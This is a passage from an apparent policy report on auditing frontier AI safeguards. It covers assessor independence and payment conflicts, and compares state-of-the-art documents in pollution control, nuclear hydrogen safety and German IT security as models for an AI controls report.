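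The EU AI Office's Code of Practice deals more directly with technical evaluation. Companies that sign it agree to have qualified independent outsiders evaluate their models for systemic risk, in addition to their own evaluations. A company can skip the outside evaluation if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It can also skip it if it has searched properly and found nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. This second exception is understandable while there are few assessors, but it gives companies little reason to help train more.

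For research after a model's release, signatories to the Code also give suitable outside evaluators free access to its most capable versions and to versions with fewer safeguards, and agree not to sue them for good-faith testing. Brundage and colleagues recommend similar legal protection for assessors who follow good practice.

None of these rules involves regular inspection of the assessors' work on frontier safeguards. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" to do this, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. The nonprofit would set standards, subject to government approval, and could revoke an assessor's accreditation.

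### What happens when the company pays

A ban on payment by results addresses the crudest form of bribery, but the hope of repeat business puts a subtler pressure on verifiers. The credit rating agencies show how damaging that pressure can be when unchecked. Before 2008, the banks that sold mortgage-backed securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and a bank that disliked one agency's standards could take its next deal to a rival. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official US inquiry into the crisis, found in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

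Conflicts of interest explain only part of this. The rating agencies also relied on models that underestimated how far house prices could fall across the whole country at once, and an honest agency using those models would have misjudged the risk too. This is a worry for AI assessors, whose methods are far newer. It's difficult to separate the effects of greed and error on the agencies' ratings, because nobody assigned banks to different ways of paying for ratings and compared the results.

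In Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, researchers did almost exactly that with pollution audits. Factories there had to hire private auditors, whom the state had approved, to measure their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran an experiment over two years with 473 factories. About half kept the old system, under which the factory chose and paid its auditor. For the other half the researchers changed four things:

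- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent teams went back to a random sample of factories and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those of the independent teams.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), while repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many of the false readings clustered just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit. The factories also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations.

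Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, which makes it hard to argue that the old system merely attracted dishonest auditors. The state had already approved these auditors, so accreditation alone did not ensure honest reporting under the old system. California's IVOs may face similar pressures if the companies they assess can choose and pay them.

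The experiment can't show which of the four changes helped most, because the treated factories got them as a package. Auditing a language model also differs from auditing a chimney. Everybody agrees on what a gram of dust is, but two biosecurity specialists can disagree about what counts as "practical help". Gujarat also had plenty of auditors. If only four organisations can test frontier safeguards competently, and two of them have worked for Developer A, random assignment can only choose between the other two.

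Back-checks look easier to transfer. A second team could send Developer A 300 fresh requests a few days after Assessor B had finished, before anyone changed the model. If Assessor B had reported no failures, the second team could easily find two by luck, but luck would be a poor explanation for nine. If both teams ran equal tests on an unchanged system, the chance that one team would find all nine failures is 2 × 0.5⁹, or one in 256. Assessor B might still be honest and just less skilled, but the registry would need to investigate.

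The share of audits that inspectors should repeat depends on how many audits there are. Suppose an assessor falsifies every report and inspectors repeat one audit in five, chosen independently. If the assessor does 15 audits in a year, inspectors have about a 96% chance of repeating at least one. If it audits only three AI developers, they would repeat none about half the time. With so few frontier developers, it may make more sense to repeat every important test than to copy the sampling rate of a large market.

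A registry could also check its own data, at no cost, for clustering like that found in Gujarat. Developer A's entry reports a method of evasion that worked on exactly two requests, the most its control allows. One such entry is no cause for suspicion, but if ten developers all reported exactly two, somebody should repeat the tests.

A pooled fund for AI audits could work much like the one in Gujarat. Developers would pay a levy in proportion to their size, and the fund would appoint and pay the assessors, so a developer could not directly reward a lenient assessor with more work. The main weakness is that if developers elect the fund's board, the conflict of interest moves from the assessors to the board.

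An assessor can depend on a company for access as well as money. According to NDTV, METR is funded by donations and accepts no pay for its evaluations, but AI companies give it model access and free usage, which it also relies on for its research and engineering. Six METR employees now have Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems, though not to customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence as a requirement for evaluators, including holding no equity in the company they evaluate. That is a good rule, but a nonprofit that has built a year's work around access to one company's systems would also be hurt by losing that access.

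Fixed terms of access would help. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about the limits on access. If the developer also had to maintain access until an agreed date, it could not respond to a critical report by withdrawing access early. A pooled fund cannot guarantee this by itself, since only the developer can grant access.

### Whether competition makes auditors better or worse

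Keller Scholl, a critic of the IVO model, has argued that auditors who compete for developers' business will favour speed and low cost. For example, Assessor B might charge $400,000 and take six weeks, while Assessor C charges $150,000 and takes one. If each week's delay to a launch costs Developer A $5 million, the total cost is $30.4 million with Assessor B and about $5.2 million with Assessor C. If both supply the same badge and customers can't tell a good audit from a hasty one, Developer A has a strong reason to choose Assessor C. Audits were meant to solve the problem of hidden quality, but the quality of the audits is then hidden too.

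In this example, nearly all the difference comes from the delay. A fund that paid both assessors the same fee would barely change Developer A's preference. If the fund also chose the assessor, that preference would have no effect.

Supporters of the IVO model, including Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a nonprofit that has promoted it, reply that this competition takes place under public oversight. The government decides which auditors qualify, and those that cut corners can lose their status. Supporters therefore expect auditors to compete by finding better ways to measure risk. Brundage and colleagues also argue for private auditors on the practical ground that governments may lack the expertise, staff and agility to do all of this work themselves.

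The disagreement depends on whether anyone will notice a bad audit and whether losing official status will hurt the auditor. SB 813 lets the agency act on misrepresentations and poor work but doesn't provide for back-checks, so a fast, shallow audit could go unnoticed until something went wrong. With catastrophic risks, that may be far too late, or nothing may ever go wrong even though the audit was worthless. An auditor that loses its IVO designation can keep auditing, since no developer has to use an IVO. The loss hurts only if customers, courts or insurers care about the label.

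Scholl's worry seems justified under the current law, and Freedman's reply describes a system that California has only partly built. The agency could still build more of it before 2028 by requiring applicants to agree to repeat tests as part of their proposed methods, and by refusing to designate auditors who let clients veto publication. Neither step would force developers to hire an IVO, but both would make the verification harder to fake for those that do.

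## State-of-the-art documents in pollution control, nuclear safety and IT security

An assessor can confirm that Developer A meets the control in its registry entry without knowing whether better safeguards exist. To establish that, somebody has to compare safeguards across the industry, publish the findings and revise them as the technology improves. Regulators and engineers in other fields have produced such documents for decades. Four of their systems differ in who writes the document, what counts as evidence and whether it is binding.

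| System | Who writes it | Main evidence | Pace of revision | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU reference documents on pollution | An EU bureau with governments, industry and campaign groups | Emissions data from working plants | Many years | Permits must respect the emission ranges |
| US clearinghouse of pollution controls | State and local permit officials, one entry at a time | Limits in permits | Continuous, in theory | None, but officials consult it when they set binding limits |
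| Nuclear state-of-the-art reports | Small international groups of experts | Experiments and computer models | Eight years or more | None |
| German guideline on IT security | Volunteers, mostly from security companies | Experts' ratings | About two years | None, but it helps to interpret a legal duty |

### The EU's emission ranges

Large factories and power stations in the EU need a permit under the Industrial Emissions Directive, and the permit has to reflect the "best available techniques" for their industry. "Techniques" covers both the equipment in a plant and how people design, run and maintain the plant. "Available" means that companies in the industry could use the technique at full scale and at a reasonable cost.

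A reference document, or BREF, identifies the best available techniques (BAT) for a single industry, such as ceramics. EU-BRITE's *BAT reference documents* also lists a few BREFs on subjects common to many industries, such as cooling and energy efficiency. EU-BRITE, the European Commission bureau in Seville that coordinates the work, was called the European IPPC Bureau until 2024.

The directive obliges the Commission to exchange information with national governments, industry and environmental groups, and the European Commission (2012) issued the rules for this exchange. For each industry, a technical working group collects data from operating plants on what they emit, which techniques they use and under what conditions. The group comments on the bureau's drafts and tries to agree on which techniques are best and how low emissions can go with them. National governments then vote on the conclusions,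 as EU-BRITE's *Science at the heart of EU Policy* explains. According to *BAT Reference Documents (BREFs)*, a page from the Turkish environment ministry, each document takes several years and involves up to 100 experts, and companies usually take part through their trade association.

The conclusions give emission ranges, which are easier to agree on than single numbers. For example, the 2017 conclusions for large combustion plants give a range of 65 to 150 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per cubic metre, as a yearly average, for large existing boilers that burn pulverised coal. A permit must keep emissions at or below the top of the range. Regulators can allow higher emissions only if the plant's location or technical features would make the cost of compliance disproportionate to the environmental benefit, and they must give their reasons.

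Industry has its own reason to accept binding conclusions. *Seville Process*, an article from the Federation of German Industries (BDI), links uniform standards to fair competition. A company in a country with strict rules doesn't want a rival elsewhere in the EU to save money by polluting more.

The process is slow. The working group for large combustion plants first met in October 2011, the Commission adopted the conclusions in July 2017, and existing plants had four more years to comply. By then some of the data were about ten years old. This is less of a problem for boilers than for most technologies, because a boiler can run for 40 years and techniques for cleaning its smoke change gradually.

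Under the original rules, regulators could set a permit limit at 150 milligrams as lawfully as at 70, and they often chose the lenient end. A 2024 reform requires them to set the strictest limit in the range that each plant can achieve. It also requires the maximum fine for the most serious violations to be at least 3% of the company's annual EU turnover. Governments had until July 2026 to write the reform into national law, so it is too early to judge the results.

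The European Environmental Bureau (EEB), a network of groups that campaigns for tighter rules, also argues that working groups should determine the best techniques in a more forward-looking way (EEB, 2024). It has a point about the method, because a group that collects data from operating plants will find the best technique already in use but will tend to miss one that nobody has yet had a reason to build.

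The ranges have certainly changed permits, because the law requires it, but it is much harder to say how much pollution the ranges have prevented. Emissions also fall when coal plants close, gas gets cheaper or the price of carbon rises, and the EU has few comparable plants outside the system to use as a control group. No independent study seems to have separated these causes convincingly.

### The American clearinghouse

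The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes decisions that permit officials have already made. A company that builds a major source of air pollution, or substantially modifies one, needs a permit first, and state or local officials usually decide case by case what technology it must use. EPA's *RACT/BACT/LAER Clearinghouse (RBLC)* is a searchable database of these decisions. The acronyms stand for three legal standards:

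- Reasonably available control technology (RACT) applies to existing plants in areas that violate national air quality standards.
- Best available control technology (BACT) applies to new or modified plants in areas that meet the standards.
- The lowest achievable emission rate (LAER) applies to new or modified plants in areas that violate the standards. Cost counts for very little here.

For BACT, the EPA has long preferred a five-step "top-down" method, which it described in a 1990 manual, although the law doesn't require it. As a hypothetical example, a coal-fired unit would emit 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year without controls.

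1. The applicant lists every option. It finds selective catalytic reduction (SCR), which uses ammonia and a catalyst to turn nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. It also finds ammonia injection without a catalyst, burners that form less nitrogen oxide, and a plasma device.
2. It removes options that can't work. Nobody has run the plasma device on a full-size boiler, so that drops out.
3. It ranks the others by how much pollution they remove.
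4. Starting with the most effective option, it weighs the cost, the energy use and any other environmental harm, such as leaking ammonia.
5. The permit agency selects the best option that has survived and sets an emission limit to match.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, supplies realistic figures for SCR. According to GAO's *EPA Needs Better Information on New Source Review Permits* (2012), the equipment removes 70% to 95% of nitrogen oxides and costs $108 million to $129 million for a typical coal-fired unit. Suppose it removes 90% here and costs $120 million, paid off over 20 years at 7% interest, plus $4 million a year to run. Each dollar borrowed then costs about 9.44 cents a year, so the annual cost in millions of dollars is

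120 × 0.0944 + 4 ≈ 15.3

The figures for the other two options are invented.

| Option | Nitrogen oxides removed per year | Annual cost | Cost per ton removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | 4,500 tons | $15.3 million | About $3,400 |
| Ammonia without a catalyst | 2,000 tons | $3.9 million | About $2,000 |
| Cleaner burners | 1,750 tons | $1.4 million | About $800 |

The company will probably argue that SCR is too expensive, since it removes 2,500 more tons than ammonia alone but costs $11.4 million more, or about $4,600 for each extra ton. The agency might reply that the average is only $3,400 per ton, and that similar plants have accepted such costs. In a top-down review, the company must explain why it shouldn't use the most effective option. If the review started with the cheapest option, the agency would have to justify every improvement.

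If the agency chooses SCR, the unit would still emit 500 tons, or one million pounds, while burning fuel that contains 20 trillion Btu (a Btu is an American unit of heat). The permit would therefore set a limit of 0.05 pounds per million Btu, and an official would enter that limit in the clearinghouse for the next agency to find.

EPA officials told GAO in 2012 that EPA's permit database contained only about half of the permits that agencies had issued. Some agencies reported late or not at all, and the law required entries only for areas that violated air quality standards. Some short-staffed states waited until they had a permit they considered noteworthy, so the missing permits may differ from those on record. If officials mostly record unusually strict permits, a reader will overestimate what ordinary plants have to do.

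Entries can also describe plants that nobody built. Karen Mongoven (2019), in *Suggestions for RACT/BACT/LAER Clearinghouse Improvement*, collected complaints from members of the National Association of Clean Air Agencies. Officials had to submit data within 30 days of issuing a permit, although construction could take years and the company might change its equipment during that time. They couldn't correct the entry later, so the box for confirming that the plant had met its limit was of little practical use.

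Members also complained that they couldn't record test results, and that too many applicants assumed they were entitled to the most recent limit in the database. A database of permits can therefore carry old compromises into new permits. Suppose a plant has a limit of 0.07 but tests show that it emits only 0.04. If the next applicant sees only the limit and gets the same one, a unit as large as the example could emit 300 tons a year more than it would need to with the same technology.

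The EPA has since dealt with some of this. By June 2026 users could export up to 72 fields for each permit, including whether someone had verified compliance. Entries showed when they were last updated and, where available, linked to the original documents. EPA staff also check entries and return those that look inaccurate to the agency that sent them. This can catch a badly copied permit, but it doesn't involve measuring emissions at the source.

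A complete database still wouldn't have affected many of the dirtiest plants. Owners of units that existed in August 1977 could put off installing controls until they made a major modification, and they often decided for themselves whether a change was major. In 2010, according to GAO, 1,277 of the 1,485 older units still in operation had no SCR. The EPA had investigated 831 units and alleged violations at 467 of them, though courts sometimes disagreed with its reading of the rules. Its settlements required around $12.8 billion of pollution controls. Investigations and lawsuits produced these results, and the clearinghouse played at most a supporting role.

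### A nuclear report on hydrogen

The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) has no power to license reactors. Its Committee on the Safety of Nuclear Installations brings together scientists, engineers and regulators from member countries. Working groups do most of the committee's work, and their state-of-the-art reports collect the latest developments on a subject (NEA, 2024).

One such subject is hydrogen, which forms in large amounts when reactor fuel overheats and its metal cladding reacts with steam. If the hydrogen burns slowly, the containment (the strong shell around the reactor) will probably survive, but a fast flame or a detonation could break it open and release radioactive material.

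Within a few years, new experiments in North America, Europe, Russia and Japan had made the committee's 1992 report on fast hydrogen flames out of date. In 1996 the members agreed to replace it, and a small group led by a German researcher, W. Breitung, wrote the new report. According to the NEA's foreword, the committee endorsed the text in December 1999. The NEA published it the following August as *Flame Acceleration and Deflagration to Detonation Transition in Nuclear Safety* (2000).

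Its most useful products were two tests that an engineer could apply to a computer simulation of an accident. The first test concerns how much the gas expands when it burns:

σ = density of the unburnt gas / density of the burnt gas

The flame should stay slow if σ is below a critical value, which depends on the mixture and its temperature. If a cubic metre of unburnt gas weighs 1 kilogram and a cubic metre of burnt gas weighs 0.25 kilograms, σ is 4. If the critical value for that mixture is 3.75, the flame could accelerate.

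The other test compares the size of the gas cloud, L, with λ, the width of the cell-like pattern that a detonation makes in that mixture:

L > 7λ

With cells half a metre wide, the cloud would have to be more than 3.5 metres across for a fast flame to turn into a detonation. A cloud can exceed both thresholds without detonating, so the tests are better at ruling out a detonation than at predicting one.

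Engineers were still using these tests many years later. NEA's *Status Report on Hydrogen Management and Related Computer Codes* (2014) includes them in a seven-step method for assessing a plant. The analyst describes the building, picks accident scenarios, simulates the gases, finds where they could burn, applies the two tests, calculates the pressure and checks whether the structure would hold. In 2020, nuclear authorities and experts from France, Finland, Britain and China compared how they managed hydrogen in the EPR, a large modern reactor. MDEP's *Technical Report on hydrogen management for EPR* (2020), which they supported, names the σ test as a typical way to check for accelerating flames. The two reports are good evidence that the tests influenced how experts analyse reactors, but not that any reactor became safer.

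Countries with access to the same research set different limits on hydrogen. France keeps it below 10% of the gas at any one spot, to prevent flames from accelerating. Japan allows up to 13% in the absence of steam, because its limit is meant to prevent a destructive detonation. Someone who didn't know these purposes might conclude that one regulator was more careless.

The report's effect on equipment is harder to see. The main device for removing hydrogen is the passive recombiner, a box with a catalyst that turns hydrogen and oxygen into steam without electricity. Belgium decided to install recombiners in 1993, and Germany's reactor safety commission recommended them for one type of reactor in 1997, both before the report came out. France decided in 2004, as part of a system that compares old plants with newer ones every ten years. Several other countries acted only after hydrogen explosions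 wrecked three reactor buildings at Fukushima in 2011. South Korea then planned to have recombiners in all its plants by the end of 2013. More governments probably acted because of the explosions than because of the report.

Fukushima also exposed a gap in what the experts had studied. The 2000 report concentrated on the containment, but the hydrogen escaped into the surrounding buildings and exploded there. In 2014 most countries still had no specific requirements for hydrogen outside the containment. A state-of-the-art report can therefore be excellent on the question its writers chose and still give readers false confidence about a related one.

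The 2014 group had also planned to weigh the advantages and drawbacks of each country's approach but decided it was too early, so its report describes the approaches thoroughly without judging which is best. The chair, who was also the lead author of the introduction and conclusions, worked for AECL, a Canadian company that had designed one of the recombiners on the market. The outside reviewer was an AECL retiree. Nothing suggests that these ties affected the findings, and people from 14 other countries took part, but in a small field experts often work for the suppliers.

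The next full report had two outside reviewers and took even longer. Canadian regulators described its progress in *Status on Draft Report on Hydrogen and Combustible Gases (SOAR) to NEA-WGAMA* (Muftuoglu, Gyepi-Garbrah and Tanaka, 2023). The committee approved the project in September 2018, and the group planned to submit its final text in December 2023.

### Kalkar and the three standards of German law

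"State of the art" is a legal term in Germany as well as an engineering one. In 1978 the Federal Constitutional Court considered a challenge to the licensing of a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, near the Dutch border. One question was whether parliament could require nuclear plants to keep up with science without writing precise safety limits into the law. The court said it could, because fixed limits would hold safety at the level of the day parliament passed them. It also distinguished three standards that lawyers still use:

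| Standard | What a company must do | Main difficulty | Example of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generally accepted rules of technology | Use methods that most practitioners accept and have proved in practice | They lag behind the best methods | Building law |
| State of the art | Use effective methods from the front of technical development, even if many companies haven't adopted them | Officials have to settle disputes between experts | Pollution control and IT security |
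| State of science and technology | Take the precautions that the latest science considers necessary | If nobody can build them yet, the plant can't have a licence | Nuclear power |

The difference matters when a good safeguard is new. Under the accepted rules, a company can wait until its competitors have adopted the safeguard, but a company that has to meet the state of the art cannot. Under the strictest standard, a company is not excused even if nobody sells the safeguard yet. That is reasonable for a nuclear reactor, but most businesses could not meet the standard if the law applied it to email.

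Germany's IT Security Act of 2015 required operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water companies, to protect their systems according to the state of the art. The EU's data protection law requires companies to take the state of the art into account when they protect personal data. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, points out in *What is "state of the art" in IT security?* that neither law explains in detail what the term means. *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (Eder, Oueslati and colleagues, 2026) finds the same gap in the EU's Code of Practice for AI.

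TeleTrusT, the German IT security association, set up a task force to fill the gap. The task force produced a guideline, and ENISA has cooperated on the English version. The edition by Bartels, Barth and colleagues (2023) covers 30 technical measures, from strong passwords to dividing up a network, as well as organisational ones. A contributor proposes a technical measure on a standard form, and other experts rate the measure anonymously. A panel then discusses the ratings and can reject the proposal.

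The form asks how widely experts recognise the measure and how far it has proved itself in practice. Each question has three possible answers worth different numbers of points, and the average scores for recognition and practice place the measure on a chart. Suppose the scale runs from 1 to 3 and a new login method scores 3, 3 and 2 for recognition but 1, 2 and 1 for practice. Its averages are about 2.7 and 1.3, so experts think highly of it but few organisations have relied on it.

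Measures are expected to move across the chart, and few standards are as explicit about how their contents become outdated. A method starts as research, becomes state of the art when it reaches the market, and may become an accepted rule once nearly everyone uses it. If researchers later find a way to break it, experts stop recognising it and companies should stop using it, even if it is still on sale.

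The weak point is the step from research to state of the art. Bartels and colleagues use market entry as the dividing line because it is easy to identify, but a product can be sold without working very well. Elsewhere they ask for products to have passed tests in practice, but the rating mostly records expert opinion, and a measure can be placed on the chart without anyone attacking it first. The guideline also leaves out cost and doesn't check whether a measure suits a particular company, so following it isn't proof of compliance.

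Many of the guideline's contributors had a commercial interest in its contents. Two worked for CrowdStrike, which mainly sells software that detects attacks on computers, and the guideline includes such software among its measures. Others worked for TÜV companies, which sell the kind of independent testing that the guideline recommends. But the guideline lists every contributor's name and, with one exception, their employer, so readers can mostly judge these interests for themselves. The Catastrophic Risk Annex had named only its two leaders by July 2026.

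TeleTrusT aims to publish a new edition every two years and has kept to that schedule fairly well. It published a complete revision in 2025, in German, English and Dutch, according to Euro Security's *TeleTrusT publishes updated guide ‘State of the Art in IT Security’* (2025). The main reason for the difference in speed is probably that rating opinions is much quicker than measuring emissions from power stations.

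Clyde & Co's *Recalibrating IT security* (2025) reports, without giving figures, that the guideline isn't binding but often comes up in audits, purchasing and official supervision. There seems to be no good evidence on whether companies that follow the guideline suffer fewer break-ins.

### What changed practice, and who paid for checks

The EU's documents have the clearest effect on what companies must do, partly because of their scientific quality and partly because their numbers go into permits with deadlines. The American clearinghouse also contains numbers, but officials can ignore entries or fail to submit them, and a plant owner who never applies for a permit avoids the whole system.

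Timing affected whether people used a document, even where it had no legal force. French reactor operators face a safety review every ten years, and German infrastructure companies had to satisfy auditors. In both cases, someone had to judge whether the existing measures were still good enough, and a published account of the alternatives helped them do so. After Fukushima, the Swiss regulator also told plants that already had recombiners to review their arrangements against the current state of the art. Without such a review, even a very good report can go unread for years until an accident draws attention to it.

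It also helped when users could apply the document directly. An engineer can calculate σ, and a permit official can copy an emission limit. The drawback is that people will copy a bad number just as easily.

None of the four documents seems to have created a market for independent checks by itself. Companies pay for checks in all these fields, but mostly because a law or permit requires it. EU law requires large combustion plants to compare their continuous monitors with reference measurements at least once a year, which provides steady work for testing laboratories. American plants hire contractors to measure chimney emissions when their permits require it. Germany's 2015 act required infrastructure operators to prove their compliance every two years through audits, tests or certificates, and the TeleTrusT guideline gave auditors a reference for comparison. In nuclear power, the hydrogen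 reports helped guide publicly funded research, while regulators did the checking. Operators also review each other's plants under a separate arrangement.

The use of the German guideline in purchasing is the best candidate for voluntary demand. A customer who names the guideline in a contract may later want proof that the supplier has followed it, and may be willing to pay more for a supplier that can provide that proof. But this customer's own data are at risk, as in the cloud registry. Few electricity customers, by contrast, have ever asked to see a power station's test results. They get the same product whether the station emits 70 milligrams or 150, and most of the smoke reaches other people.

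## Writing a state-of-the-art report on AI controls

Frontier developers face a legal test much like the one German infrastructure companies had to meet. Those that sign the EU's Code of Practice promise to evaluate their models and analyse the risks with methods that are at least "state of the art". The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* defines this as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". The chapter doesn't say who decides where the forefront is, and frontier AI has no equivalent of the TeleTrusT guideline.

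### What the Code requires

| Subject | Standard |
|---|---|
| The company's safety framework | State of the art |
| Evaluations of what a model can do | At least state of the art |
| Risk modelling and risk estimates | At least state of the art |
| Tests of whether safeguards work | At least state-of-the-art techniques |
| The safeguards themselves | "Appropriate" |
| Monitoring after release | "Appropriate" |

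Developer A must therefore test its biology safeguards with the best methods, but the safeguards themselves can be ordinary. Under the glossary, a company can meet the "appropriate" standard through best practice, defined as whatever developers accept among themselves as best. Under a recital, however, appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art, unless something less advanced can conclusively rule out the risk. The company must also be ready to justify its choice to the AI Office. A report on controls would be most useful here, because a developer can hardly justify an ordinary safeguard, and an official can hardly reject one, without knowing the alternatives.

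The Commission's request for technical standards under the AI Act defines the state of the art differently. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* quotes the request as describing it as what is "accepted as good practice in technology", which need not include experimental research. A new safeguard that works well in trials but has not been adopted by any company might therefore count as state of the art under the Code but not under the request. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) criticises the draft request as vague to the point of being circular, since it is unclear whether standards have to match the state of the art or define it.

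### The Oxford and Future Society memo

The fullest answer so far is a memo of April 2026 from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, and The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI policy. Eder and colleagues argue that if the state of the art goes beyond best practice, agreement among developers can't be what establishes it. A university lab or a campaign group could advance it too, as long as the claim is robust, for instance because it has survived peer review or because another team has reproduced the result. They propose three criteria for each measure:

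- **Availability.** Companies can adopt the measure now. If publishing the details would weaken it, partial disclosure is enough.
- **Proportionality.** No other measure gives as much protection for less burden. Where the risk is high or uncertain, a costlier measure can still be justified.
- **Verifiability.** Outsiders can check the claim from documented methods and, where there were experiments, can reproduce the results.

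Proportionality is the hardest of these to apply. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) examine how it applies to model tests. Several of them work at the AI Office but wrote in a personal capacity. Under EU law, a required test must be suitable, meaning it reveals something useful about the risk. It must also be necessary, meaning no less burdensome test is at least as informative. Finally, its burden must not clearly outweigh its benefit. If you plot every available test by burden and informativeness, the necessary ones form a curve, and the regulator has to pick a point on it.

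Mougan and colleagues compare three tests of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. HonestCyberEval is cheap to run, but it shows the model the code containing the planted flaw, so failure is reassuring but success proves little. BountyBench is closer to real work and takes more effort to set up. CyberGym covers the most flaws and appears to cost the most. None makes another redundant, so a regulator could start with the cheap test and use the others if the model does well. Mougan and colleagues admit that researchers still lack a good method for weighing information against burden, so the choice rests partly on judgement.

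Eder and colleagues propose a three-step process to keep the standard current. Monitoring would reveal gaps in existing measures, anyone with a solution could send evidence to the AI Office, and the AI Office would decide whether the solution meets the criteria and announce any change. The Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts who advise on the AI Act, would help with disputed claims.

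The results would go into a public register of state-of-the-art measures, with tiered access to the sensitive details. This would complement a control registry. A hospital could look up the best known safeguard in the register, then check the control registry to see whether Developer A uses it.

The AI Office doesn't seem to have replied to the memo directly, but it has started using roughly the memo's recommended process for a single method, embedded evaluations, in which outsiders assess a developer with access like an employee's. On 27 November 2026 it invited proposals on these evaluations. According to the European Commission's *Call for participants*, the AI Office will combine the proposals into one document, let selected experts comment on it, and discuss the state of the art at a workshop in January 2027.

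The Scientific Panel is at an earlier stage. Its members took up their posts in June 2026 and were still deciding the scope of their first work in late November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Commission has also published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study of another vague part of the Code, on who in a company is responsible for risk. It combines legal analysis with practice in other safety-critical industries and ends with a checklist. A similar study of "state of the art" would be an obvious next step.

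For now, much of the guidance comes from the Signatory Taskforce, where the AI Office meets the companies that signed the Code. At its July meeting, the AI Office restricted "marginal risk" clauses, which let a developer relax a safeguard because rivals' models already pose the same danger. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reports that companies may use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence. The decision is useful, but the taskforce consists of regulators and developers, and the memo's main point is that other experts should help set the standard.

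### What existing reports already do

The *International AI Safety Report* is the best-known survey of the field. In its second update, from November 2025, Bengio and colleagues counted at least 12 companies with frontier safety frameworks, more than double the number a year earlier, and described what techniques such as watermarking can do. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the 2026 edition, published on 3 February, found that technical safeguards are improving but still significantly limited. That assessment is probably right, but it doesn't help a developer choose between two filters.

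Researchers have also compared companies' practices with the Code itself. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* found relevant quotations from at least five companies for most of the safety measures in a version of the Code, but by design it does not judge compliance. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) covers a single clause, which requires companies to draw out a model's full abilities during tests. It compares the clause with what eight developers report doing, such as giving the model more computing time or counting a success in any of five tries as a pass.

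| Report | Names developers? | Grades measures? | What it mainly offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Sometimes | No | A survey of research on risks and safeguards |
| Frontier Model Forum technical reports | Mostly describe the industry as a whole | No | Current practice and its weaknesses |
| Singapore Consensus (first edition, 2025) | No | No | Priorities for future research |
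| *Mapping Industry Practices* | Yes | No | Precedents for the Code's measures |
| Future of Life Institute's elicitation indicator | Yes | No, it helps to grade companies | Reported practice on one clause |

A state-of-the-art report could take its list of candidate measures from these documents. It would still have to judge how well each safeguard performs and how good the evidence is, which none of the documents attempts.

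### How to produce the report

The editors should start by defining the report's scope, including parts of the business that are easy to overlook. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* notes that biological evaluations have mostly covered ordinary public products, with less attention to settings such as trusted access programmes, where vetted users face fewer restrictions. Nuclear experts made a similar mistake when they studied hydrogen inside the containment but not in the surrounding buildings.

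Each chapter then needs a lead author. The rules for the EU's Scientific Panel, on EUR-Lex, offer a sensible model. For each task, the chair and secretariat appoint a rapporteur and contributors, considering their expertise and possible conflicts of interest.

The call for evidence should be open to everyone, and all submissions should use the same form. GovAI says biological evaluations are hard to compare because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ, so the form should cover the system tested, the attackers' skill, the number of attempts and failures, the cost and the source of funding. Contributors should also submit disappointing results. Otherwise the report could include the one trial in which a safeguard worked and omit the four in which it failed.

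A simple scale would be enough to grade the evidence:

| Grade | Evidence for the measure |
|---|---|
| A | Two or more independent teams reached similar results |
| B | One independent team tested it |
| C | The developer tested it and disclosed the method and figures |
| D | The developer described it, or experts recommend it |

The grade shows how strong the evidence about a safeguard's effect is. The report should state the size of the effect separately, since there can be grade A evidence that a safeguard is nearly useless.

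Some of the best evidence will be confidential. Two editors without ties to the developer could read it, publish a summary, and explain why the rest is confidential. A result that no outsider had seen would stay at D, regardless of what the developer claimed.

Experts will also disagree, and averaging their judgments hides this. If five of seven experts think a measure works and two think attackers will soon get round it, the report should give the split and let the two dissenters explain their view in a signed statement. Developers should see a draft and correct factual errors, but the editors should list every change they make in response.

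A yearly edition would fit the Code quite well, because companies have to reassess their frameworks at least every 12 months and generally update the reports on their most capable models every six months. A material improvement in evaluation methods is also a reason to update a model report early, so a new entry could have legal consequences almost immediately. Between editions, the editors should be able to withdraw an entry within days.

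A possible table of contents:

1. Risks, products and attackers covered
2. How the editors chose and graded the evidence, with their funding and interests
3. Summary table of the best available measure for each risk, its grade and whether it is good enough
4. Safeguards against biological and chemical misuse
5. Safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks
6. Protection of model files from theft
7. Controls against loss of human oversight
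8. Company-level controls, such as who may switch off a safeguard
9. How safeguards perform in combination
10. Risks for which no known measure is good enough
11. Dissenting statements
12. Measures added, downgraded or withdrawn since the last edition

A restricted annex would hold the sensitive results. The Cloud Security Alliance could use the same outline for its planned report, but the report would not have the Code's legal backing.

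### Judging one safeguard

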